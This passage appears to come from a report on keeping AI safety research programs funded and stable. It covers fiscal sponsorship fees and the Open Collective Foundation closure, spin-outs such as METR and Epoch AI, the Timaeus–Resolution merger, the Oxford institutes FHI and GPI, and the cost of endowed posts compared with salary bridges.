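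The 8 percent fee is realistic, since it falls within Ashgro's range and is one percentage point above what Convergence Analysis and SparkWell charge. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) surveyed 100 American sponsors of all kinds and found fees of 8 to 12 percent among those offering only comprehensive sponsorship, and 6 to 8 percent among those offering only preapproved grants. Some sponsors charge much more. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* sets a fee of 15 percent for comprehensive projects that join after June 2026, and at that rate the invented program would save $60,000 a year by leaving.

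The $240,000 is a guess, based on $150,000 for one more staff member at the program's current rate and $90,000 for the audit, insurance, lawyers and software. If the program's two existing administrators could do most of the extra work, it might need only $120,000, and on cost grounds it should already be independent. The calculation leaves out the one-time cost of moving and the hours the program's leader would spend on a board and tax filings.

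Takagi warns against choosing a sponsor mainly by its fee. The sponsor's financial health, key staff and understanding of its legal duties matter more.

### When a sponsor closes

Many sponsors are financially weak. In the survey by Petkeviciute and colleagues, 22 percent had less than one month of cash and another 26 percent had one to three months. About half of the sponsors with budgets under $10 million did not recover their full costs. Only about one in seven of the sponsors contacted gave usable answers, and the weakest may have been the least likely to reply. Even a 10 percent fee may be too low. The Software Freedom Conservancy acknowledges in its *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* that its 10 percent generally doesn't cover all the work it does for a project.

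A sponsor must keep the money in a restricted fund for the project's purpose, but this obligation doesn't guarantee that the money is still there. Takagi notes that a struggling sponsor may use project money to pay its own administrative costs. This is easier to do, and harder to detect, if the sponsor mixes project money with its other money. In the survey, 12 percent of sponsors didn't track project money separately, and 11 percent weren't sure whether they did.

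Open Collective Foundation (OCF), an American sponsor with more than 600 projects, closed in 2024 before it reached that point. Strode (2024), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, wrote that OCF had tripled in size during the COVID-19 pandemic without building the systems to support its growth. In its email to projects, Open Collective Foundation also blamed the number of complex services it offered and the fees it paid to the company that ran its software. It had stopped accepting new projects in late 2023 but concluded that it couldn't afford the necessary repairs. The closure followed this timetable:

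| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 28 | OCF announced that it would close |
| March 15 | Last day for projects to receive donations |
| June 30 | Last day for projects to have employees |
| September 30 | Last day to spend or transfer money |
| December 31 | Planned date of dissolution |

Projects could spend their money and close, move to another sponsor, or transfer their money to another charity. In October 2024, Acuay and Westdijk reported in *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* that many projects had found new sponsors or formed their own charities and many others had to stop work. They gave no numbers. By then, the foundation had one employee left and the remaining project accounts were frozen.

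Even this orderly closure would have been very hard on a research team. Suppose the invented program had been at OCF and received its $2 million on January 1. On June 30, all ten people would have lost their employer, and the program would have had three more months to find another organization to hold the remaining $1 million or so. If the funder had planned to pay an installment in April, OCF could not have accepted it.

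The new sponsor might also have charged a fee on the balance. OCF had itself charged 8 percent on money that projects brought from other sponsors, according to *2023 Network Announcements and Reflections*, a post to Code for America's network of volunteer groups. At that rate, a program moving $1 million would have paid $80,000, on top of the fee it had already paid OCF.

Finding a new sponsor would not have been easy either. In the survey, which predates the closure, 28 percent of sponsors had temporarily stopped taking new projects, mostly because they lacked capacity. Sponsors turned away almost one project for every two they accepted. OCF's closure left hundreds of projects looking for a new sponsor at the same time.

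### Contract terms that protect a later exit

Colvin warned in 1993 that projects run into legal trouble on leaving when nobody agreed the terms of separation at the start. A program in comprehensive sponsorship has the most to lose, because without a contract it owns nothing. These terms would protect it:

- The program's leaders can end the agreement and move the program to another sponsor or to a new charity of their own. The Nonprofit Law Blog advises funders to read the sponsorship agreement before making a grant and check that it includes exit rights.
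- The sponsor will transfer the program's data, code, copyrights, name and website when it leaves.
- The sponsor keeps the program's money in a separately tracked restricted fund, and will transfer the whole unspent balance by a fixed date without charging an exit fee.
- The sponsor will ask funders to redirect any installments they haven't yet paid.
- Staff stay on the sponsor's payroll until the new employer is ready, for as long as the program's money lasts.
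- The sponsor gives at least six months' notice before it closes or stops accepting the program's donations. OCF's projects had 16 days' notice of the donation deadline.
- The sponsor sends monthly accounts and warns the program if its own cash falls below an agreed number of months.

Some sponsors will refuse some of these terms, and a sponsor that is running out of money may be unable to keep anyone on its payroll, even if it has promised to. The funder is in the best position to insist on the terms because it can ask for them before it pays the first installment, after which the sponsor holds the money.

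## Leaving a host by becoming independent or merging

In a spin-out, a program leaves its host and becomes a separate legal organization. The host agrees to the move and hands over the program's staff, unspent money and property. Researchers who resign and start their own organization without such an agreement have to raise new money and may have to leave their code and data behind. In a merger, the program joins another organization and comes under that organization's board.

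### The steps of a spin-out

Salaries can stop if a program leaves its host's payroll before the new organization can pay anyone, so the order matters:

1. The program's leaders recruit a board. The directors control the new charity in law, so they need to be in place before it signs anything important.
2. The new organization incorporates, applies to the IRS for tax-exempt status, and opens a bank account.
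3. The host and each funder agree in writing on what happens to the money. The host usually transfers the unspent balance as a grant, and funders redirect any installments they haven't paid.
4. Staff leave the host and start with the new employer, on the same day if possible. Their health insurance, pensions and work visas may all depend on who employs them.
5. The host signs over the code, data, copyrights, website and name. Outside agreements, such as an AI company's permission to use its models, may need new signatures.
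6. For a few months the host keeps running the payroll or the accounts for a fee, while the new organization hires people to do this itself.

The money can be the hardest part to move. Rethink Priorities, a research charity that also sponsors outside projects, held $6.6 million for eight of them at the end of 2024, more than a third of its cash. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) lists $1.36 million of this for Epoch AI, which left in early 2025. As the sponsor, Rethink Priorities owned that money, so Epoch couldn't simply withdraw it.

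A departing program's money could also have to go back to the funder if the grant agreement names the host and the funder hasn't agreed to a transfer. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it may have to return restricted gifts if it doesn't meet the donors' terms. It returned $1.7 million to donors in 2023 and $400,000 in 2024, for reasons not stated in the accounts.

Hosts also do work that a program may not notice until it leaves. In 2023 Rethink Priorities set up a British subsidiary so it could employ people living in Britain. A sponsored program with two researchers in Britain can use a subsidiary like this, but after a spin-out it would have to arrange its own way to employ them.

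### Four programs that became independent

The Safe AI Forum, which convenes scientists from around the world to discuss extreme risks from AI, began in 2023 as a sponsored project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), FAR.AI always meant the arrangement to be temporary. The two teams began transferring the forum's activities only after it had obtained tax-exempt status, and FAR.AI announced in May 2025 that the transfer was complete. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity to provide continuity.

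The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left the University of Oxford in 2021, seeking the greater flexibility of a nonprofit. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, sponsored it temporarily. Temporary sponsorship by a second host is useful for a program that wants to leave a university before its own charity can hold grants. GovAI planned a conference, student prizes and perhaps more policy advice, and expected to spend about two years finding out which activities were worth keeping.

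GovAI legally separated from its host, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but kept close ties with it. GovAI worked in the same building, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, still held a post at the institute. The timing turned out well, because the institute closed in 2024.

METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, started as ARC Evals, a project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). METR described the project as "largely siloed" from ARC's other work, which must have made it easier to separate. In 2023, METR announced that it would become a standalone nonprofit after what it called an incubation period at ARC.

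ARC then gave METR $4,553,935, which Kindora's *Alignment Research Center*, a profile based on tax filings, lists as a grant for a "program spin-off." METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, so the grant could have paid for about six and a half months of its work. ARC's total assets fell by half that year, to $3.7 million, according to Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*, so ARC gave METR more than it kept. Donors may have originally given much of the grant money for METR's work.

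METR's tax return lists 11 paid employees and officers for 2024. Six of them also received money from a related organization, $458,000 in total. If that organization was ARC, as seems likely, the six probably moved from ARC's payroll to METR's partway through the year.

Epoch AI, which publishes data and forecasts on AI progress, began in April 2022, hosted by Rethink Priorities. In its report on 2022, Epoch listed 13 people, many part-time, and one grant of $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy. It called Rethink Priorities' operations team a core part of its success.

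Epoch set up its own corporation before it left its host, Rethink Priorities. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, a copy of the corporation's tax return, shows that in 2024 the corporation took in $180,010, spent $84,231 and paid its four officers nothing. The whole program spent about $3 million that year, according to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, so nearly all of the work still ran through Rethink Priorities. Running a small corporation for a year gives a team practice at handling money before anyone's salary depends on it.

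After the move in early 2025, Epoch had its own board and began publishing details of its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff and spending of $5 million in its first year of independence.

The same few people sit on several of these boards. Gleave joined the Safe AI Forum's board and was an unpaid director of METR in 2024. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was on Epoch's board in January 2026 and had been on GovAI's advisory board when it relaunched. Directors who know the field help a new organization, but a board made up entirely of them may be slow to question a research direction that their friends also favor.

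### How Timaeus merged into Resolution

Timaeus started with $143,000 that four people directed to it through Manifund in August 2023. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced the organization that October. Timaeus planned to work on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning for systems, such as neural networks, in which many different internal settings produce the same behavior. It also worked on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Its other main activity was training new researchers.

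By the end of 2024, Timaeus had published a series of papers confirming key predictions of the theory and had applied its techniques to models with billions of parameters. It had also added research that could produce useful results sooner. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totaling $1,557,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. Timaeus left its sponsor, Ashgro, but stayed independent for only about a year.

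Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit first called Sequent, began in May 2026, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*. Its founders came from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team. The AISI researchers are a case of departing staff, since their former employer, a public agency, continues without them. Timaeus brought its leaders and research agenda. Four of the seven founders Resolution names came from Timaeus, but the research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist.

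The founders had a scientific reason to combine. They think singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, but it can't show what behavior to target. The AISI team worked on scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, which could supply that target. Oversight methods in turn depend on what models are likely to learn. If separate organizations exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have few chances to combine such results.

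They also had practical reasons. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold their strongest models from groups without good security, and a large organization can spread the cost of security over many projects. Resolution also expected to raise money more easily than several small organizations could. Coefficient Giving approved a grant of up to $160 million, part of it conditional, six weeks after their first conversation.

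Manifund presents this as a major success for its early grants. It treats the $143,000 as a stake in a startup and calculates that the stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. But a donor owns no share of a charity, and the $160 million also pays for many people who never worked at Timaeus. Manifund also had an interest in the result, since it published the calculation while raising money for its next round of grants, and it chose Timaeus as an example after seeing how its early grants had turned out. A large later grant shows that Coefficient Giving liked Resolution's plan, but it is too early to know whether the research will succeed. Still, the small grants clearly helped a new team survive long enough for larger funders to notice it.

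The original agenda has survived in part. The researchers have better funding, and Resolution still lists singular learning theory among its interests, but as one topic within learning theory, which is one of five areas. The others are scalable oversight, game theory, the study of models' "personas," and heuristic arguments, which aim to explain what a model knows without a full proof. Resolution has since added a team for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be a rational agent. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes the team's plans to work on concepts, trust and game theory.

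The list doesn't mention developmental interpretability by name. Work on it probably continues, since the Hugging Face page *Timaeus* lists it as an interest and shows models still being published in July 2026. The training of new researchers is less certain to continue, because Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. It admits that this may reduce opportunities for such people.

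The merger didn't cause all of these changes. Timaeus expected from the start to widen its research, and had already done so by 2024. There is also no sign yet that Resolution is neglecting singular learning theory. But a funder who gave money in 2023 specifically to build up that subject and train people in it now has to ask how much of Resolution's work still serves that purpose.

### Whether independence makes a program last

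An independent program can hire, publish, choose its partners and decide how to keep its reserves without a host's approval. Rethink Priorities held only cash and money market accounts in 2024, while Epoch AI's *Our funding* describes investing part of Epoch's money in semiconductor and AI shares. The shares could pay for more research if the AI industry grows quickly, but they also make Epoch's runway depend partly on the stock market.

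Independence didn't free Epoch from its main funder, which has been Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) from the beginning. At the end of 2024, Epoch said it wanted new funders to diversify its support. Its published list of donations of $70,000 or more gives these totals:

| Period | Coefficient Giving | Other donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to December 2024 | $13.2 million | $0.2 million | 99% |
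| January 2025 to October 2026 | $34.6 million | $2.0 million | 94% |

The list leaves out small gifts, the size of one grant from Schmidt Sciences, and income from clients, which include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union's AI Office. Coefficient Giving supplied about 83 percent of the $10.3 million that Epoch raised from all sources in 2025, and gave it another $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch has far more money than it had under its sponsor, but it would still be in serious trouble if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

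METR found a much wider range of supporters. No source provided half or more of its revenue in 2024, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. Even without ARC's grant, METR's revenue that year would have exceeded its spending by more than $800,000. METR now lists support from large American foundations such as Packard and Pew, individual donors, pooled funds and UK AISI, as well as a small contract with the European AI Office. Its first large institutional support came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organization TED.

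METR's legal independence probably helped, since governments and foundations want an evaluator that no other organization controls. But Epoch is independent too, so METR's subject may have mattered more. Governments and the public have an obvious use for warnings about dangerous AI systems, while a program on an obscure alignment question would have trouble attracting the same donors whatever its legal form. METR also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies, so it will miss some of the new money that other safety groups expect from AI company shares.

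For the invented $8 million program, the direct cost of independence is fairly small. Suppose it leaves its sponsor after two years with $4 million unspent. Its own costs are $2 million a year, and it has been paying the sponsor an 8 percent fee, or $160,000 a year. As in the earlier comparison, independence replaces that fee with fixed costs of $240,000 a year. The program also spends $60,000 on lawyers and other moving costs, and pays the sponsor $80,000, its usual fee, for six more months of help.

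| | Stay with the sponsor | Become independent |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| One-time costs | $0 | $140,000 |
| Cost per year | $2,160,000 | $2,240,000 |
| Runway | 22.2 months | 20.7 months |

Becoming independent shortens the program's runway by about a month and a half. Over two years it adds $300,000 in costs, which is the $140,000 plus $80,000 a year. The program gains financially if independence brings in more than $300,000 that it couldn't have raised through a sponsor. If no new donor appears, it runs out of money sooner, and its leader will have spent months on contracts and board meetings instead of research or fundraising.

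Some programs become companies instead. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, still had $1.9 million at Rethink Priorities at the end of 2024. It now has a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Manifund estimates this company raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. A company can sell its services, which gives it regular income that most research nonprofits lack. However, investors may want it to drop research that no customer will buy, and the host can't simply give charitable money to a for-profit company.

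GovAI, METR, Epoch and the Safe AI Forum all survived leaving their hosts, but these successes can't show how often spin-outs work, because failed ones leave fewer public records. An organization announces that it has become independent, while a project that gives up on the idea may just stay with its sponsor, and one that runs out of money may stop updating its website. A researcher could get a better estimate from sponsors' audited accounts, for example by finding out what all eight projects on Rethink Priorities' 2024 list were doing five years later. Comparing projects that left with similar ones that stayed would also help, since the projects that leave are probably already larger and better at raising money.

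### When a merger serves the research better

A merger makes most sense when the research needs something a small team can't get on its own, such as secure access to the newest AI models or a large computing budget. It can also help when the next step depends on another group's methods, as the Resolution founders believe theirs does, or when a program has good researchers but nobody who wants to run an organization. The ten people in the invented program would gain little from having their own auditor and board if an existing institute could provide both.

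A merged program loses some control over its direction and may also depend on fewer funders. Timaeus had received money through Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Coefficient Giving as the "sole funder to start," although Resolution hopes to raise money from others later. If Coefficient Giving withdrew before then, Resolution would lose funding for singular learning theory and all its other subjects at once.

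The work may also become more expensive to rescue. Timaeus once advertised starting salaries of $70,000 to $140,000, whereas Resolution pays well above the norms for nonprofits and universities. Higher pay should help Resolution keep researchers who could work at AI companies, but a new funder who wanted to save only the work on singular learning theory would have to match those salaries or lose researchers.

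Resolution tries to protect its separate agendas by giving a few research directors substantial control over hiring, team culture and research direction. That control offers less protection if the organization can cut a director's budget. A program joining a larger organization should try to get a written commitment to its budget for about the first two years, and should ask for the right to leave with its code, data and unspent grants if the organization drops the subject. Its funders can strengthen the budget commitment by restricting their grants to the research question.

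Joining an AI company would solve the problem of access to models more directly. Resolution decided against it because its founders might find evidence that alignment is very hard, which would be easier to publicize from outside. They also worried that a company would draw them into urgent work on its current methods. Research on a neglected question is especially vulnerable to that pressure, because few people at the company would object when the researchers moved to something else.

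## University posts on temporary and permanent money

Universities have regular income from tuition, public funding and old gifts, so they can pay a researcher for decades without another grant. But a program can be based at a famous university for as long as it exists and never receive any of that income. Academics call salary "soft money" if it comes from temporary grants and "hard money" if it comes from a university's permanent budget or endowment. An endowment is money that a university keeps invested, spending only a small share each year.

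### Four kinds of university home

People use the phrase "a university home" for at least four arrangements.

A grant-funded center has a name, a director and often its own offices, but it relies on grants to pay its staff. A fixed-term researcher, such as a postdoc, has a contract that ends on a set date, usually within a few years. A department pays its permanent academics from its regular budget. In the United States, a permanent academic career normally starts on the tenure track, a trial period of several years. At the end of it, the university either gives the person tenure, which strongly protects them against dismissal, or lets them go. An endowed chair is a professorship that the university funds with income from a donor's gift.

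| Arrangement | Who pays after the first grant | Who hires | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant-funded center | New funders, if the center finds any | The university, usually through the host department | The department or university closes it, or the grants run out |
| Fixed-term researcher | A new grant, or nobody | A project leader chooses and the university employs | The contract expires |
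| Permanent or tenure-track post | The university's regular budget | The department | The university refuses tenure, cuts the post or doesn't refill it |
| Endowed chair | Income from the endowment | The department, within the terms of the gift | Rarely, though the university may leave it vacant |

One program can combine permanently and temporarily funded posts. If a tenured professor directs a center and everyone else there is on soft money, the professor loses only the title of director when the center closes, while the others lose their jobs. A funder considering a center such as CoRe Safe AI at Carnegie Mellon University would need to ask which salaries, if any, the university has promised to pay from its own budget.

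Hard money can run out too. University College London announced in February 2026 that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies, a center for research across the arts and humanities, at the end of July. According to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes 'utopian' Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026), the university considered the institute financially unsustainable and suggested that faculties support such work themselves.

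Chairs last much longer. Oxford's chair of moral philosophy dates from 1621. The student newspaper Cherwell reported that the university had added the Sekyra Foundation's name to the title after the foundation gave £2.8 million. Spending 4 percent of that sum a year would provide £112,000, enough for one academic salary and little else.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding, and it lasted 19 years. FHI did early work on existential risk, meaning threats that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and was one of the first academic groups to study AI safety. It was a grant-funded center within the Faculty of Philosophy the whole time.

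*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's account, reports that until 2016 about 60 percent of FHI's money came from the Oxford Martin School, which the entrepreneur James Martin had funded. The rest came equally from the insurer Amlin and private donors. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time, and FHI grew to around 40 people.

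Much of the £13.3 million was never spent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires, and then a freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising that began in 2020. FHI's staff counted 308 emails between the university's approval of one small grant and the day they could start spending it.

FHI's own employment practices made the freeze more damaging. FHI gave people contracts of two or three years because the university made dismissal almost impossible, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30 percent were offered an extension. Short contracts work well for a group that can keep recruiting. But if the eight researchers in the invented alignment program had two-year contracts at a host that extended 30 percent of them and then froze hiring, two or three would be left in the third year, and $1 million or more in salary money would go unspent.

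In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. FHI's closing statement attributes this to growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford's public explanation was brief. A spokesperson told Cherwell that the university had taken a "difficult decision." *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, quotes a university statement saying that Oxford regularly considers how best to organize its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

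Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to throttle FHI. The chair of the faculty declined to be interviewed, so the account mostly lacks the faculty's reasons. But some of FHI's own people also blamed the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that it had constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg acknowledges that FHI put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty.

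A scandal also weakened FHI. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The university told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The freeze had started more than two years before the email became public.

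Whoever was more at fault, FHI did not close for lack of donors. It had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. More grant money could not fix this mismatch and probably made it worse, because each new hire meant more work for administrators who gained little from FHI's success.

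FHI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, couldn't help much either. At FHI's request, it asked the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but staff told Ough that this was badly received. Open Philanthropy would have had more influence in 2018, before it paid. It could then have asked for a written limit on how long the faculty could take over each hire, and for the right to move unspent money to another host.

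Senior staff also discussed handing management to a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university altogether. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued the connection with Oxford. GovAI, once FHI's largest team, had left in 2021.

FHI's researchers and research questions have fared much better than the organization. Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, and others went to AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits. By the time FHI closed, several organizations were studying questions that almost nobody had worked on in 2005. A funder who cared only about the questions might call FHI a success, though the funder lost several years of research it had already paid for because of the hiring freeze.

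### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did similar work in a more conventional way. It used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good, and published heavily in academic journals. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, it started in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million promised by two private donors. Open Philanthropy later recommended two more grants, totaling £2.4 million, for its operating costs.

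The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was part of the same faculty as FHI and kept hiring after the faculty froze FHI's recruitment. Ough mentions it as a comparable organization that survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and suggests that traditional academics found its work easier to recognize. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Its closing page gives no reason, so the closure isn't evidence that money ran out or that the university lost patience.

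The page does list 14 placements for GPI's predoctoral researchers, recent graduates who worked there before starting a PhD in economics. Two went to the University of Chicago, two to the London School of Economics, and others to Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. This is an excellent record for a small institute. The list doesn't show how many of the 14 will work on GPI's questions, and their new departments will expect dissertations that impress economists in general.

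Permanent posts elsewhere can support a temporary institute, as three careers at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) show. Hilary Greaves, the founding director, is still a professor of philosophy at Oxford. Her successor, Eva Vivalt, explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to do the job. Both could run GPI without their careers depending on its next grant. David Thorstad, a postdoctoral fellow from 2020, had no such post, and he left for an assistant professorship at Vanderbilt University in August 2023, two years before GPI closed. He kept an affiliation with GPI and continued to publish on its subjects.

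Three people can't represent the whole staff, but a funder could use this pattern deliberately. A new institute can borrow a director who holds a permanent university post by paying the university for the director's time. If the institute fails, the director returns to that post and can continue the research, though probably without a team.

### The Uehiro gifts

A third Oxford center became permanent. In the late 1990s the Uehiro Foundation, a Japanese ethics charity, began discussions with the university that led it to fund a professorship of practical ethics. Julian Savulescu, who took the chair, persuaded the foundation to pay for a research center as well, which opened in 2003. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2024-25* (2025), the foundation later endowed a replacement institute, which the university inaugurated in October 2024, less than six months after FHI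 closed. The University of Oxford's *Director* (2026), a job advertisement published in July 2026, offers the institute's directorship on a permanent contract.

FHI is an unusually close comparison, because both centers began in the Faculty of Philosophy within a few years of each other, worked on human enhancement, and shared an office building for years. But the Uehiro Foundation paid for a professor first and expanded from there, so the center always had a senior member of the faculty whose job didn't depend on the center. The foundation also kept up its support for more than twenty years. The Uehiro Institute, like the center before it, is closely involved in the university's ordinary work. It helps teach a master's course that attracts many well-qualified applicants, whereas FHI deliberately spared its researchers from teaching.

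Practical ethics was also an established part of philosophy, which helped. Oxford might well have refused the same gifts in 1999 if they had been for work on superintelligence. The endowed institute has also moved from the faculty to the university's Humanities Division, so even its supporters may have seen advantages in answering to someone other than the faculty.

### Making the university promise a job

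The Uehiro Foundation waited two decades before endowing an institute. A funder that wants to move faster can make a permanent post a condition of the first grant. Britain's research councils, the public agencies that fund most academic science there, tried this on a large scale in 2004 with their Academic Fellowships.

Times Higher Education reported that each fellowship was worth £125,000, paid to the university in equal installments over five years, and that the university had to guarantee the fellow a permanent academic job at the end. CORDIS's *UK commits over 30 million euro to increasing the number of permanent academic positions* adds that universities first applied for fellowships in subjects of their own choosing, then held open competitions to fill them. A university therefore committed to a post before it knew who would hold it. The government hoped to create up to 200 fellowships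 a year and announced a budget of £23 million, enough for 184 full awards.

The grant came to only £25,000 a year. If a fellow cost the university £40,000 a year, for example, it would have to pay the other £15,000 a year, or £75,000 over the five years, and then the full £40,000 a year indefinitely.

The scheme required every university to promise a permanent post, but researchers who already had such a promise couldn't apply. Brian Iddon, a member of Parliament, asked the government why. Patricia Hewitt, the minister responsible, replied that the guarantee was a requirement on the university, and that further support from the scheme was unnecessary if a university had already committed itself to someone (Hansard, 2004). Excluding these researchers was meant to stop public money from paying for jobs that universities were going to provide anyway.

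It couldn't stop this completely. A university could still use the scheme to replace a professor who was about to retire, leaving the total number of posts unchanged. That would have been a partial failure for the research councils, but the funder of a neglected alignment question might not mind, because a department that replaces a retiring computer scientist with an alignment researcher has still created a permanent post on the question.

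These accounts all date from the scheme's launch, before any university had to honor a guarantee. Later figures on other British fellowships are encouraging, but it is easy to read too much into them. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds astronomy and particle physics, surveys people whose fellowships have just ended. In STFC's *Analysis of Fellowship Questionnaires 2024* (2024), 12 of 13 former fellows had jobs, all of them permanent. At the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, 91 percent of former postdoctoral fellows held permanent academic posts, according to Times Higher Education's *Nine in 10 British Academy postdocs get permanent academic jobs* (2025).

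Both funders choose a small number of very strong applicants, many of whom would have found permanent jobs without a fellowship. A fair test would compare the fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected. The guarantee might matter more for a researcher whose subject has no obvious place in any department, but we can't tell from these figures.

In an earlier survey, STFC (2021) found that four fellows had moved their fellowships to a different university, three of them because the new university had offered them a "proleptic" post, a permanent job agreed in advance that starts when the fellowship ends. A funder can encourage universities to compete for fellows in this way by letting researchers take their grants with them. *High-flyers get lost in space*, in Times Higher Education, described an older review that found many universities did not tell fellows whether a permanent job was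 likely. Keith Gull, who chaired the review group, compared the process to Darwinian selection.

### What permanence costs

The surest way to pay for a post forever is to endow it. If the university spends a fixed share of the endowment each year, called the payout rate, the sum required is the annual cost divided by that rate. For a post that costs $300,000 a year at a 4 percent payout:

$300,000 ÷ 0.04 = $7,500,000

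| Payout rate | Endowment for a $300,000 post | Endowment for the whole $2 million program |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $10.0 million | $66.7 million |
| 4% | $7.5 million | $50.0 million |
| 5% | $6.0 million | $40.0 million |

The funder of the hypothetical program could use its $8 million to pay for eight researchers and their support staff for four years, or to fund one professorship permanently, with $500,000 left over.

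Even a permanent endowment can keep paying for a post only if its investments earn enough. Suppose the endowment covers the post's full cost of $300,000 in the first year. If it earns 6 percent a year and pays out 4 percent, it grows by 2 percent a year, while the cost of the post rises by 3 percent. After twenty years the endowment pays about $446,000 and the post costs about $542,000. The university has to find the other $96,000 elsewhere or leave the post empty for a while to let the fund recover.

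The same arithmetic applies to Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute for mathematicians. Its $10 million from Coefficient Giving would produce $400,000 a year as an endowment, enough for one $300,000 post and a third of another. To employ a team, the institute will have to spend the capital and raise more. It could do more with the money if some of its mathematicians came on leave from permanent university posts, as Vivalt did at GPI, because they would need support for only a year or two and would have jobs to return to.

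A salary bridge is much cheaper. The funder pays the full cost of a new post at first and a smaller share each year, while the university takes over the rest and promises to keep the post afterward. For a post that costs $200,000 a year:

| Year | Funder's share | Funder pays | University pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $200,000 | $0 |
| 2 | 80% | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | 60% | $120,000 | $80,000 |
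| 4 | 40% | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| 5 | 20% | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Total | | $600,000 | $400,000 |

From the sixth year, the university pays everything. Endowing the same $200,000-a-year post at a 4 percent payout would cost $5 million, more than eight times as much as the bridge. In principle, the funder could fund bridges for all eight researchers in the invented program for $4.8 million and have $3.2 million left for staff, workshops and computing.

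No university is likely to take all eight researchers. If one stays for 25 years after the bridge ends, the university pays another $5 million even without pay rises, so the funder is asking it to accept a cost many times larger than the grant. A department will agree mainly when it already wants someone in roughly that field. The eight would probably have to apply to several universities, some would fail, and the team would break up. A funder who cares about the research question may accept that, but it would be a poor outcome for a program whose members need to work together every day.

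The schedule also gives the university a reason to back out. By the end of the third year the funder has paid $480,000 and the university $120,000, but the university's costs are about to rise sharply. A new dean with a budget deficit may decide that the promise was only a statement of intent. A contract that requires the university to repay part of the grant if it withdraws would help. So would appointing the researcher to the permanent post on the first day, because someone with tenure or a permanent contract is much harder to remove than someone who has only been promised one.

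### When a professor changes subject

The main objection to paying for permanent academics is that they can stop working on the funder's question. Tenure protects their freedom to choose their research, and their department usually cares more about whether the work is good than whether it is about alignment. A professor funded at 35 could spend the next thirty years on something else.

Research groups and individual researchers do change topics. FHI concentrated on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years and had largely moved to AI and global risks by the early 2010s. In the 2024 STFC survey, one of the 13 former fellows had left their research area within about a year. The other 12 had permanent posts within the council's remit, but that remit covers several large branches of physics, so some may have changed topics without it showing in the survey.

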